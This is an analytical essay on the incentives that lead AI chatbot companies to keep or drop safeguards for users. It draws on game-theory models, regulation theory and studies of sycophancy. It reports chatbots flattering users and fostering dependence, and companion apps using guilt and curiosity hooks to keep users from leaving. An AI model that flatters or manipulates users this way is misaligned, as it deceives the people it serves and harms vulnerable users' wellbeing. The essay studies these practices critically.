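Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Fortune that the company had found "synergies" between its safety work and building models that appeal to business customers. "Businesses value trust and reliability," he said. A bank that offers its customers a chatbot takes the blame when the chatbot goes wrong. The bank therefore has reason to test the product first, compare suppliers and write its requirements into the contract, which few ordinary users could do. The Stanford Daily's *Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei urges students to combine innovation with responsibility* (2026) reports that Daniela Amodei, the company's president, told business students that building a successful AI company and doing good for the world are compatible.

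The argument extends beyond customers. Skilled engineers can choose their employer, and some prefer one whose promises they believe. Long-term investors lose money if a scandal drives users away. Insurers have reason to charge a chatbot company more for cover against lawsuits, or to refuse it, if its safeguards are poor. Good safeguards may also prevent some lawsuits, which are no longer rare. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) mentions one law firm that represents about 50 clients over harms it attributes to ChatGPT.

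In an August 2026 report, Ambrose urges policymakers to encourage AI companies to write their own safety standards, as makers of manufacturing equipment and other products have done. Meta already requires a parent's approval before teenagers can use its AI characters, and OpenAI predicts users' ages. Industry groups could build on such efforts to write shared standards on emotional dependency and self-harm. Parental controls are central to the proposal, and they help the business case for safeguards because they bring in a customer who cares about safety. Few teenagers will pick an app for its time limits, but a parent might, and a parent can fit the limits to a particular child.

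Ambrose's report supports some regulation alongside the market. It asks Congress to require device operating systems to offer a setting that marks a user as a child, and it supports rules on referring children in crisis to help. The America First Policy Institute's *Child Safety Through Parental Authority* also favors putting parents in charge, but argues that companies currently have no incentive to build the tools parents need. That claim is too strong, since OpenAI has built some, though this doesn't show why it did.

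Investors and staff can also push against safeguards. Miller (2024), in *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*, describes a Senate hearing in September 2024 at which former insiders warned that huge investments would undermine voluntary promises. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said the job had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". William Saunders had resigned from OpenAI after the company cut back his team. A resignation like his removes someone who would have defended a safeguard. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher who had worked at Microsoft and Google, said that promotions and pay rises encourage the remaining staff to launch products quickly.

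Public trust may matter less than the business case for safeguards assumes. Fortune (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which more than three quarters of Americans said they trusted AI only rarely or sometimes, even as use kept climbing. Many people evidently use AI despite distrusting it, though a company with an unusually good reputation might still win customers from its rivals.

### The competition argument

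Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that companies can quietly go back on voluntary commitments that no longer suit their growth plans. *Friend or Tool?* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that they might want to because a friendly chatbot drives engagement and revenue, much as friendliness does on social media. When OpenAI released the less friendly GPT-5 in August 2025, user complaints led it to partly restore the previous model within a day.

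Engagement can also be a sign of a good product. An OpenAI spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company tracks whether users return because this shows that they find ChatGPT useful. That is often true, but a count of returning users does not distinguish a student who came back for help with algebra from someone who felt unable to stop.

Users also struggle to see how safe a chatbot is. They notice at once whether it is warm, quick and clever, but they learn how it handles a suicidal crisis only if they have one. OpenAI estimates that only about one in 670 weekly users shows explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. To the rest, a chatbot with excellent crisis safeguards looks much like one with poor safeguards. The safeguards everyone notices are mostly irritating ones, such as age checks and refusals. When Character.AI's users complained that the company had ruined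 its app, they listed guardrails alongside advertisements and usage limits, according to 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’: Character.AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like*.

Teenagers who dislike a safeguard can switch to another app. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found that after Character.AI stopped letting teenagers chat with its characters, small developers sought them out on Reddit. Dennis Colley, who launched the app HereHaven in January 2026, was trying to attract people who were leaving Character.AI. "You'd be stupid not to, right?" he said. He put HereHaven's core users at about 16 to 25 years old. Minh Luong gained the first 10,000 users of his app, OpenCharacter, by commenting on Reddit and paying a few TikTok influencers. He let users connect AI models whose safety training had been removed. Many such apps check age only with a tickbox.

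These users can end up with less protection of every kind. Seewa AI, another small companion app, promised encrypted conversations, but its developer, Noé Campo, could read all of them. Rudolf Fancsiki, who runs a role-play app from Romania, told the Bureau that stronger age verification would only drive users away. Meetali Jain, a lawyer who represented a bereaved mother in a case against Character.AI, called the competition for the company's former users "a race to the bottom".

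The Bureau's interviews show that some teenagers left Character.AI for laxer apps, but not how many. Seewa AI had nearly 400 users and OpenCharacter had 100,000 by Luong's count, while Character.AI had millions. Nobody seems to have measured what share of the teenagers who left switched to a laxer app, and some may have stopped using companion chatbots.

Government bans can have the same effect. When Australia began barring children under 16 from the largest social networks in December 2025, less restricted apps rose to the top of Apple's download chart, according to Bloomberg Government's *Alternative Social Media Apps Surge as Australia Teen Ban Starts* (2025). The third most popular, Coverstar, described itself as the safest alternative to TikTok for children aged 9 to 16, so at least some families looking for a replacement may have wanted a safe one.

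A safeguard's design also affects how many users it drives away. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, quotes users who accept sensible limits for minors and want platforms to prevent sexual material. They object to sudden, total restrictions that also take away emotional and creative support, and ask for alternatives and time to adjust. A company that follows this advice would probably lose fewer teenagers than one that suddenly bans them.

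### A game between two firms

A simple game makes the disagreement more precise. Two firms each earn 10 a year, and running a safeguard costs a firm 2. If only one firm drops the safeguard, it also takes 2 from its rival, because some users prefer the product without the safeguard. But any firm without the safeguard faces an expected loss, L, from scandals and lawsuits. L is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability, so a 1% chance each year of a lawsuit costing 300 makes L equal to 3.

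| What the firms do | Profits | If L = 1 | If L = 3 | If L = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the safeguard | 8 each | 8 each | 8 each | 8 each |
| One drops it, the other keeps it | 12 − L and 6 | 11 and 6 | 9 and 6 | 7 and 6 |
| Both drop it | 10 − L each | 9 each | 7 each | 5 each |

If the rival keeps the safeguard, a firm earns 8 by keeping it too and 12 − L by dropping it. If the rival has already dropped it, the firm earns 6 by keeping it and 10 − L by dropping it. In both cases, dropping the safeguard is more profitable whenever L is below 4, which is the cost of the safeguard plus the profit that the firm takes from its rival by dropping it.

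When L is above 4, each firm keeps the safeguard on its own, as the business case predicts. Between 2 and 4, each firm drops it, although both would earn more if both kept it. At L = 3, for example, each earns 7 instead of 8. The competition argument predicts this outcome, a prisoner's dilemma in which each firm's best move leaves both worse off. Below 2, the firms earn more if neither has the safeguard, so they would not want an agreement to keep it. Harm to users matters here only to the extent that the firms pay for it, so at L = 1 they would earn more without the safeguard even if it saved lives.

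The dilemma exists only because dropping the safeguard attracts the rival's users. If users didn't care, a firm would keep the safeguard whenever L was above 2, and its own interest would match the two firms' joint interest. If users preferred the safer product, and a firm lost 1 to its rival by dropping the safeguard, the firm would keep it whenever L was above 1. With L between 1 and 2, competition would make both firms keep a safeguard that they would jointly prefer to drop. Much therefore depends on whether users join or leave a firm that drops a safeguard, which researchers can test.

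L also varies between firms. A famous company with billions of dollars has a lot to lose in court, but Campo's one-person business, with about $100 a month in recurring revenue, has very little. If L is 5 for one firm and 1 for the other, the first keeps the safeguard and earns 6, while the second drops it and earns 11. A large company can therefore keep its safeguard and still lose teenage users to a small one that lawsuits hardly threaten.

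Firms that compete year after year may escape the dilemma. Suppose L is 3 and both firms agree to keep the safeguard as long as the other does. A firm that breaks the agreement earns 9 instead of 8 in the first year. Its rival then drops the safeguard too, and the firm earns 7 instead of 8 in every later year. If the firm values each year's profit at a fraction d of the previous year's, the later losses add up to d + d² + d³ + ... = d/(1 − d). These losses are at least as large as the first-year gain of 1 when d is one half or more.

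A firm near failure is therefore a poor partner in such a pact. Suppose it values next year's profit at 90% of this year's, provided it is still in business, but has a 50% chance of surviving. Its d is then 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45, so breaking the pact is more profitable than keeping it. Once the firm breaks the pact, its healthy rival also does better without the safeguard.

The pact also depends on how quickly each firm notices the other cheating. If the rival takes an extra year to notice, the cheating firm earns its higher profit for two years, and d must be at least about 0.71 for the pact to hold. Safeguards such as crisis detection are hard to observe from outside, so cheating could easily go unnoticed for that long. Outside testers like Common Sense Media shorten the delay, so companies that want to keep their safeguards have a selfish reason to welcome the testers.

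Both camps recommend shared standards. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights wants large developers to agree with smaller platforms on basic protections for teenagers, because teenagers will otherwise find the platform with the weakest protections. Ambrose wants industry coalitions to develop standards that apply across platforms. Shared standards can spread knowledge even where companies would keep their safeguards anyway, but they are needed to counter competition only if L is too low for each company to keep its safeguards on its own. An industry standard also doesn't bind a developer who never joins. Partly for this reason, an article in Tech Policy Press argues for a legal duty of care instead, which it says would create a level playing field and reward responsible companies.

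### What users reward in experiments

Researchers have tested users' reactions most thoroughly for sycophancy. A company that trains its model to flatter people less is adding a safeguard, but it loses customers if users then like the product less.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments. In one, 804 participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which human readers had judged them to be in the wrong, then read an AI reply that either sided with them or did not. In the other, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic AI's answers 9% higher in quality and their own likelihood of using it again 13% higher. The sycophantic AI also left them less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the conflict.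 Participants described the chatbot as objective or fair about as often whether or not it flattered them, which suggests that users have trouble noticing the sycophancy.

In the live experiment, however, the researchers had instructed the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Few companies would sell such a product. The result shows that people prefer approval to condemnation, but it is weak evidence of what a company would lose by making its chatbot neutral.

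Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 500 people hold short conversations with three unlabelled chatbots and then choose which they would most want to keep talking to. One chatbot was sycophantic, one was neutral and one challenged the user's views. The sycophantic one received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one tended to say that it gave the most objective advice. So a company that offered only the neutral or challenging style would disappoint a majority, but more than four people in ten preferred one of those styles.

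In a separate experiment, the same team assigned 1,364 people to one of the three chatbots or to none. Those with a chatbot talked to it every other day for three weeks. The sycophantic chatbot's users felt more understood by it as time went on, so its appeal did not wear off. They also reported slightly less satisfaction with their real social lives than the neutral chatbot's users did (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The participants had agreed to a schedule, so the experiment doesn't show who would have come back by choice.

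Other experiments suggest that users reward flattery only up to a point. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini four personas: one that put accuracy first, two that were sycophantic to different degrees, and the model's ordinary behaviour. When a simulated user pressed the model to accept a wrong answer, the accurate persona was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary model 59.6% and the most sycophantic persona 8.7%. They then had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of the personas and 198 others use one for feedback on emails. People found the accurate persona less respectful and less satisfying than the rest, but they rated the sycophantic personas no higher than the ordinary model. The quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly between personas.

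*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence against a race towards ever more flattery. Each of the 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a set of thirty, on matters such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Before some of the decisions, they talked to an ordinary chatbot or to one instructed to be more sycophantic. They rated the more sycophantic one slightly less useful and slightly less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though this difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. The researchers acted on some of these choices, so the answers had consequences.

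Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, but this tendency had shown no significant trend since 2024. The economists suggest that companies may already provide roughly as much validation as users want. Participants also preferred GPT-5.2 to the older GPT-4o, choosing it again 5.6 percentage points more often, so a company can evidently win users by making a better model without making it more flattering.

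Taken with the accurate persona's poor ratings, these results suggest that a company that flatters users less than its rivals do may lose some of them, while one that flatters them more gains little. The market would then tend to keep sycophancy near its present level rather than reduce it. The subject of the conversation probably matters too. Sycophancy was most popular in the studies of personal problems, where a dependent or distressed user is most at risk, and least popular in the study of economic decisions. The studies differ in other ways, so this pattern is only suggestive.

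Short trials may also overstate the appeal of flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o pleased its test users, but the company's most vocal users hated it once everyone had it. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Fortune, guessed that this was "a New Coke phenomenon", after the soft drink that won taste tests and then failed in the shops. If Piper is right, companies that look beyond their short tests have a commercial reason to limit flattery. But vocal users are not typical, and the people who came to depend on the flattering versions had little reason to complain.

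### How companion apps respond to goodbyes

A company can also hold on to users by making it harder for them to leave a conversation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how companion chatbots reply when a user says goodbye. They had a language model play the user on six popular apps and say goodbye after four exchanges, and they collected 200 replies from each app. They sorted the manipulative replies into six types, including complaints that the user was leaving too soon, suggestions that the chatbot would suffer, and hints at something interesting that the user would miss.

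| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye | Carried advertising | Sold premium features |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% | Yes | Yes |
| Talkie | 57.0% | Yes | Yes |
| Replika | 31.0% | No | Yes |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | No | Yes |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No | No |

The average for the first five apps is 37.4%. Flourish is a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation, a company whose legal purpose includes some public good. Its result shows that a companion chatbot can let users leave. The audit does not show whether staff at the other companies wanted these replies or whether the models learned them from training data, but in either case the companies could have tested for them.

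De Freitas and colleagues tested the effect on people by having 1,161 adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. The chatbot then sent one of six replies. After a neutral farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 further messages. When the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other four manipulative replies kept them for 42 to 63 seconds. The paper's headline claim that manipulation raises engagement up to 14 times fits the number of messages, but the time people stayed rose at most about sixfold.

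Curiosity and anger explained why people stayed, but enjoyment did not, and many replied out of politeness. The researchers examined 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in about three quarters of them the person said again that they wanted to leave. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, hinting that there was more to say worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so the tactic does not need a long relationship. A company that judged its product by the number of messages sent would count these extra messages as success.

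If the business case is right, such tactics will eventually drive customers away. De Freitas and colleagues tested this by showing 1,137 other people a single farewell from an invented app and asking them to rate their reactions from 0 to 100. After a message in which the chatbot grabbed the user's arm, the average intention to stop using the app was 74, compared with 46 after a neutral message. The intention to speak badly of it was 67, compared with 35, and agreement that the company deserved a lawsuit was 37, compared with 17. The hint of something more to say, which had kept people longest, produced no significant increase on any of these measures.

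In the game's terms, crude manipulation raises L, but a subtle hook may leave it unchanged. Companies that follow their customers' reactions would then drop the clinging and the threats and keep the hook. The experiment may understate the hook's long-term drawbacks, because people who encounter it every night might come to resent it. It also measured opinions about an imaginary app, and none of these experiments measured revenue.

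### How the source of revenue changes the pressure

A company's revenue model determines which safeguards are expensive. For example, a break reminder might reduce the time people spend with a chatbot by 10% without making anyone leave, and an age check might drive away 5% of users of every kind. An app funded by advertising would lose about 10% of its revenue from the reminder, because it could show fewer advertisements, and about 5% from the age check. An app with a flat monthly subscription would lose nothing from the reminder and might save on computing, but it would still lose 5% from the age check. On these assumptions, companies that rely on advertising have more reason to avoid limits on time, and both kinds of company have reason to avoid any safeguard that makes users leave.

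Apps that charge subscriptions still have an incentive to foster attachment, because attachment leads people to start and keep paying. Campo's app allows ten free messages a day and charges $12.49 or $24.99 a month for more. Campo also built a system that emails people who have been silent for several days, with a sample message that reads "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?" Colley's app offers unlimited free messages but charges for longer replies and more personas. Luong told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that the aim in this business is to "just maximise engagement". The average OpenCharacter user spent about 30 minutes a day on the app, and the top 1% spent three to four hours.

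The study of goodbyes only weakly supports the idea that advertising is worse. The two apps with the highest rates of manipulation, PolyBuzz and Talkie, carried advertisements, but so did Chai, which had the lowest rate of the five that sold premium features. Flourish had neither advertisements nor premium features, but it was the only app built around wellness. Six apps are too few to separate the effect of revenue from that of purpose.

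Ambrose defends advertising because it pays for free services, which matter most to children in poorer households. A ban on targeted advertising to children would, in Ambrose's view, leave them with fewer resources. This argument has some force, since a safeguard doesn't help a child who can't afford the product that has it. But a company funded by advertising earns its money from the child's time and attention, so it would lose revenue by limiting that time. Ambrose would require chatbots to disclose paid content. Users would then know who is paying, but the company would still gain as much from a longer conversation.

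Selling to businesses should weaken an AI company's incentive to keep lonely people talking to its products. According to TechRadar, Dario Amodei contrasts companies that prioritise engagement and advertising with Anthropic's focus on business customers, and presents that focus as a way to avoid compromising the company's values. A firm that buys an AI model to write software gains nothing if its engineers grow fond of the model. If the firm pays by use, the supplier still profits from heavy use, but the firm can save money by cutting unproductive conversations.

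The trustworthiness that businesses pay for may not protect the people most at risk, however. A software firm wants a model that is accurate, secure and predictable, and has no particular stake in how the supplier's chatbot treats teenagers. Some benefits will carry over, since a model that tells an engineer about a mistake may also be more likely to contradict a deluded user. But crisis banners, age prediction and alerts to relatives are separate systems, and buyers of coding tools will not ask for them.

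Some business customers want fewer safeguards. In 2020 the companion app Replika ran on OpenAI's technology, and many of its users fell in love with their chatbots. Hill and Valentino-DeVries recount that some of OpenAI's staff thought the arrangement too risky, while others argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI prohibited developers from using its tools for adult content. A supplier that sells to a companion app comes to depend partly on that app's engagement, even if the supplier shows no advertisements itself. Suppliers that focus on business customers also still face commercial pressure. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*, reports that Amodei admitted Anthropic struggles to balance safety with profits.

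## The view that safeguards last only under the threat of law

A company may also protect its users because it fears what legislators, prosecutors or courts will do if it doesn't. Some people think this fear explains most voluntary safeguards. They argue that companies restrain themselves to prevent or shape a rule, and that the restraint fades once the rule looks unlikely. In *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, Lyon expressed this suspicion about businesses that had begun to protect the environment voluntarily, writing that their sudden shift to cooperation seemed "strange, if not downright suspicious".

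Economists worked out much of the theory by studying pollution. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, separate market motives from political ones. A firm first adopts whatever protection pays for itself through customers, staff or investors, and the threat of law explains anything it does beyond that. The view is compatible with the business case for safeguards, but implies that this case justifies only limited ones. In the game between two firms, the threat raises L, the expected loss from dropping a safeguard.

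### Making a campaign not worth its cost

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) starts from the fact that getting a law passed is expensive for consumers, who have to find one another, agree on a demand, pay for a campaign and win over legislators. In the model, companies first decide how far to restrain themselves, and consumers then decide whether a campaign is worth its cost. If they campaign, politics determines how strict the law will be. The companies foresee this, so they restrain themselves just enough that a campaign isn't worth its cost. They deter consumers from campaigning by making them better off, whereas established firms usually deter a newcomer from entering a market by making entry less profitable.

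An invented example shows how much voluntary restraint it takes to head off a law. Suppose a law would raise the strictness of chatbot safeguards from 0 to 80, a parents' group values every point equally, and campaigning for the law would cost the group the equivalent of 30 points. If the companies do nothing, a successful campaign would leave the group with a net gain of 50 points, so it campaigns. If the companies voluntarily go to 50, a law would add only 30 points, which would merely cover the cost of the campaign, so the group has no reason to campaign. The group is as well off as if it had campaigned and won, and the companies have avoided the last 30 points.

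Campaigns can also fail. If the law passes with probability p and the campaign costs K, the group expects to gain p × (80 − s) by campaigning when the companies are already at strictness s. To prevent a campaign, the companies need to set s at 80 − K/p.

| Chance that the law passes | Cost of the campaign | Voluntary strictness that prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 | 50 |
| 75% | 30 | 40 |
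| 75% | 24 | 48 |
| 50% | 30 | 20 |
| 37.5% | 30 | 0 |

Voluntary restraint falls faster than the threat of a law. When the chance of a law drops from 100% to 50%, voluntary strictness drops from 50 to 20, and it reaches zero while the chance is still above one in three. Voluntary strictness rises when campaigning for a law becomes cheaper. Bereaved parents who testify before a legislature probably make a campaign cheaper, because they attract attention that a group would otherwise have to pay for.

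The model fits chatbots less well in one respect, because their safeguards are easier to undo. A factory that has installed a chimney filter will probably keep it after the campaign ends, but a chatbot company can loosen its age prediction with a software update. The parents' group must therefore stay ready to campaign again to keep what it has won. If regrouping is harder than the first campaign was, the company can relax its safeguards somewhat without provoking another one.

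### Bargaining in the shadow of a law

*Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) studies a regulator and a firm that negotiate under the threat of a law. Suppose that safeguards of strictness q cost the firm q² and are worth 20q to the public, so the net benefit is greatest at a strictness of 10, where the firm pays 100. The regulator wants a law that requires 10 and has an even chance of getting it. Without an agreement, the firm expects to pay 50, so it will sign any agreement up to a strictness of about 7.1, which costs it 50. The regulator can gain too, because an even chance of the law has an expected net benefit of 50, and any agreement between about 2.9 and 7.1 has a larger one.

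Both sides therefore prefer any agreement between 2.9 and 7.1 to the gamble. If the chance of the law passing rises to 90%, the range becomes 6.8 to 9.5, and if it falls to 10%, the range becomes 0.5 to 3.2. A voluntary agreement at a strictness of 3 could mean that the threat of a law was weak, or that the threat was stronger but the regulator bargained badly.

In *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), the same two economists showed that with a single firm, some agreement of this kind always exists, and that a greater threat generally produces more protection. A strong enough threat can produce the ideal level, partly because a firm that chooses its own methods may spend less than it would under a law. With several firms, each may hope that the others will do enough to prevent a law. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2000) found that some firms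 still have a reason to take part while the rest free-ride. Among chatbot companies, that would leave the large ones paying for safeguards while small companion apps benefit from the absence of a law.

### The enforcement pyramid

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) recommends that regulators use tit for tat. The regulator cooperates first, punishes a firm that cheats and forgives one that returns to cooperation. This requires a range of penalties, which the book pictures as a pyramid. Most of the work happens at the wide base, where inspectors try persuasion. If that fails, the regulator sends a warning letter, then imposes civil penalties, then prosecutes, then suspends the firm's licence, and finally revokes it.

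The intermediate steps matter because a single drastic penalty is hard to use. A regulator that can only take a television station off the air will rarely do it, and the station's owners know that. A state would have the same problem if its only power were to switch off a chatbot that millions of its residents use. The civil penalties in Adam's Law give California a threat it can plausibly carry out.

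A second pyramid applies to a whole industry. The state begins by letting the industry regulate itself. If companies abuse that freedom, the state moves to enforced self-regulation. *Regulatory Theory* describes this idea of Braithwaite's as one in which businesses play a large part but the state sets norms, monitors and enforces. Adam's Law resembles this step, since operators assess their own risks and an outside auditor checks their controls. The next steps are direct commands, first with penalties that officials may choose to impose and then with automatic ones. Ayres and Braithwaite prefer the bottom of the pyramid, where rules are cheapest and most flexible, but they think companies stay there only because the top exists. They warn that to "lop the tops off the enforcement pyramids" makes self-regulation less likely to work.

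The evidence for this view is suggestive. In a study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies, one group had enormous powers, such as the power to take over banks or stop oil production, but hardly ever used them. The data could not show whether these agencies achieved more than others. Braithwaite's fieldwork in nursing homes explains more about how a threat works inside a firm. One administrator welcomed inspections because "without them we'd have no power with the proprietor". A wellbeing team at a chatbot company could use a pending bill in the same way, to win an argument with colleagues who want faster growth.

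The evidence from nursing homes also complicates the claim that firms restrain themselves only out of fear. Some managers cared deeply about residents, others cared mainly about profit once care met a minimum standard, and the same person could act from either motive on different days. Ayres and Braithwaite recommend that regulators use tit for tat with all of them, because it lets managers act on their better motives while keeping a penalty ready for those who don't.

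### What the view predicts

If companies respond mainly to the threat of law, their promises should cluster around hearings, lawsuits and votes. This is easy to check, but finding that pattern wouldn't do much to rule out other explanations. A lawsuit over a death also frightens customers, so a company that cared only about its reputation would announce new safeguards in the same week. The company's staff may also learn from the lawsuit about a harm they had missed.

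If this view is right, companies should also promise slightly less than the law they fear would require. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from the Joint Commission on Technology and Science of Virginia's legislature, describes two bills from that year's session that would have required chatbots to remind users every 30 minutes that they were not talking to a human. A company hoping to prevent such a law might volunteer a reminder every hour or two, while a company concerned only with its users would choose whichever interval worked best in tests.

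If safeguards last only under the threat of law, they should weaken when legislation stalls. This prediction is the clearest difference between this view and the others. If the market rewards a safeguard, the company should keep it after a bill fails, because its customers are the same as before. If competition alone erodes safeguards, they should weaken whether the bill advances or stalls. Any weakening could be hard for outsiders to see.

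If this view is right, safeguards should also be stronger where the threat of law is stronger. A White House executive order discourages states from passing burdensome AI laws but exempts child safety, and JCOTS reports that several states concentrated on minors for this reason. Companies would therefore do more for teenagers than for adults, as OpenAI has done with ChatGPT for Teens. But parents are also demanding customers, and most people think children need more protection, so this pattern alone is weak evidence for the view. The SAFE BOTs Act would provide a better test if Congress passed it. The bill would require break reminders for minors after three hours and bar states from legislating on the same subjects, so on this view, companies that now do more than it requires would have less reason to continue.

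Companies that can't stop a law may try to shape it. California's earlier chatbot law, SB 243, began with broad support from advocacy groups. Many withdrew their support after lawmakers made substantial changes that industry representatives had asked for, including exemptions for smart speakers and video games. Seven other states have since modelled proposals on the law, so companies that win an exemption in California may not have to lobby for it again elsewhere.

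### Whether voluntary action heads off a better law

The threat of a law can work as described and still leave the public worse off, if a modest promise prevents a law that would have protected people better. In the example of the parents' group, no parent lost anything, but only because they could see what the companies were doing and knew what it was worth, and real people may judge less carefully.

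Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments with voters, activists and government officials. They asked how strongly people supported strict environmental rules, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink, then described a voluntary measure and asked again. The measure was either shallow (containers with 30% recycled content) or deep (70%), and either half or all of the companies took part. Even modest measures reduced support for the strict rule in all three groups, most of all when every company joined.

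Malhotra (2019) also simulated the political outcome. Supporters of regulation prevailed in 68% of cases without voluntary action, 16% when every company adopted a shallow measure, and 4% when every company adopted a deep one. The shallow measure had about four fifths of the political effect of the deep one, so an industry trying to avoid a law at the lowest cost would get every company to sign something weak. The experiments concerned recycling and similar matters, though, and people who fear for their children may be harder to satisfy.

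Self-regulation can also weaken officials' push for a law. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, a regulator must spend effort to get a law through the legislature. The better the firm already behaves, the less a law would add, so the regulator makes less effort and the law becomes less likely. If the two sides then negotiate a voluntary agreement, the regulator bargains from a weaker position, and the public ends up worse off than if the firm had done nothing in advance. But if the regulator can legislate and cannot negotiate, the firm's early restraint leaves the public better off. Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, find a similar trade-off: self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays.

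The loss is real only if the better law was reasonably likely to pass and work. Laws cost money to write and enforce. Dana and Nadler accept in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* that voluntary measures can save some of that money, but they add that the benefits may be smaller than those of regulation and depend on genuine effort. For chatbots, the companies' safeguards have not prevented legislation. JCOTS counted sixteen states that had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026, presumably using a broader definition than Tobey and colleagues, who counted twelve companion bot laws in September. Some of those laws might have been stricter if the companies had promised nothing, but legislators might also have known less about what to require.

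### Whether voluntary practice matures into law

Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, argues that promises are often an early stage of law, and objects to the threat view because it presents the two as substitutes. Airlines adopted safety practices through their trade associations, and the US Federal Aviation Administration later based rules on those practices. Wildeford expects AI to follow a similar route. A company writes its own policy, governments turn such policies into shared goals, companies find out what works, and the result becomes accepted practice. If too few companies follow it, or it proves too weak, legislators can make it compulsory and add to it, since by then they have evidence that it is workable.

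Accepted practice can also gain legal force without a new statute. When a court decides whether a company was negligent, it often looks at what similar companies do. Once several chatbot companies alert parents to signs of self-harm, a company that doesn't may find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care. This should make common safeguards last longer, because dropping one becomes evidence against the company. It may also discourage companies from being the first to introduce a safeguard, since doing so helps set a standard by which courts may later judge them.

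On this argument, a promise that lasts only three years has succeeded if a law then requires what was promised. Chatbots offer some support for this. OpenAI introduced age prediction and break reminders before Adam's Law, and JCOTS cites the companies' voluntary safeguards as evidence that the law could feasibly require such measures. Braithwaite, who helped devise the pyramid, has also moved towards this view. His *Responsive regulation* describes leading companies raising the standard of self-regulation and then dragging the laggards up towards it.

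However, Wildeford's account still depends on the threat of law. Accepted practice becomes law only if legislators act, and Wildeford concedes that public promises restrain companies only as long as governments and the public pay attention. Aviation also had decades to develop its standards, while AI changes far faster. Companies that write the first version of a practice can choose what it leaves out. A law that copies their version would bind companies that hadn't adopted the practice and make the promise harder to withdraw, but it would give users of the leading chatbots few protections they didn't already have.

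### Who holds the view about chatbots now

Many critics of chatbot companies go further and want laws in place of threats. NYU Stern's *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025) points out that Sam Altman announced erotica for verified adults about a month after OpenAI had promised to put teenagers' safety first. The article concludes that this "demonstrates why self-regulation is insufficient". The example does not fully support that conclusion, because the erotica was meant only for adults. But OpenAI could keep its promise while offering erotica only if it could tell teenagers from adults, and its age prediction was not yet ready.

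The Virginia report makes a fuller case. The commission had received the two chatbot bills for study, and its chief policy analyst, Kira Allmann, wrote the report. Hendrix (2026) interviewed her about it in *Virginia Eyes AI Chatbot Rules as Observable Risks Warrant Action*. Allmann compared the problem with social media, where voluntary commitments had been "largely ineffective at addressing harms" and companies kept the data that researchers needed while legislators waited for conclusive science. She acknowledges that the evidence linking chatbots to emotional harm is mostly correlational, but argues that the harms already visible justify a law, which could also compel companies to release better evidence. The report recommends six principles, each with options for legislators.

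| Principle | Examples of the options |
|---|---|
| Mitigate extreme harms for all users | Crisis protocols; an easy way to report harmful conversations; no posing as a licensed professional |
| Target design features rather than content | Break reminders every two hours; easy exits; default models with limited sycophancy and no romantic role-play |
| Mandate transparency and accountability | Risk assessments and incident reports filed with state agencies; civil penalties |
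| Enable user choice and autonomy | Parental controls; settings that let users opt in to riskier features |
| Enable legislative learning | A review of the reported data after one year |
| Engage affected communities | Young people's views on draft bills |

Several of these options address weaknesses in the theory of threats. Campaigners can respond to a weakened safeguard only if they learn about it, and mandatory incident reports would help them do so. The report's options would also cover any chatbot capable of emotional conversation, even if it isn't marketed as a companion, because a 2025 British survey found that teenagers' preferred companion was ChatGPT. They would also give adults safer default settings, which most of the pressure for laws about children would not achieve.

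The report is weakest on enforcement. Virginia has no agency with the technical expertise to oversee an AI law, and attorneys general everywhere have too few staff for all their consumer cases. One of the two bills would have allowed penalties of up to $50,000 per violation, with each day counted separately, but under the theory even a large penalty deters little if a company is very unlikely to face it.

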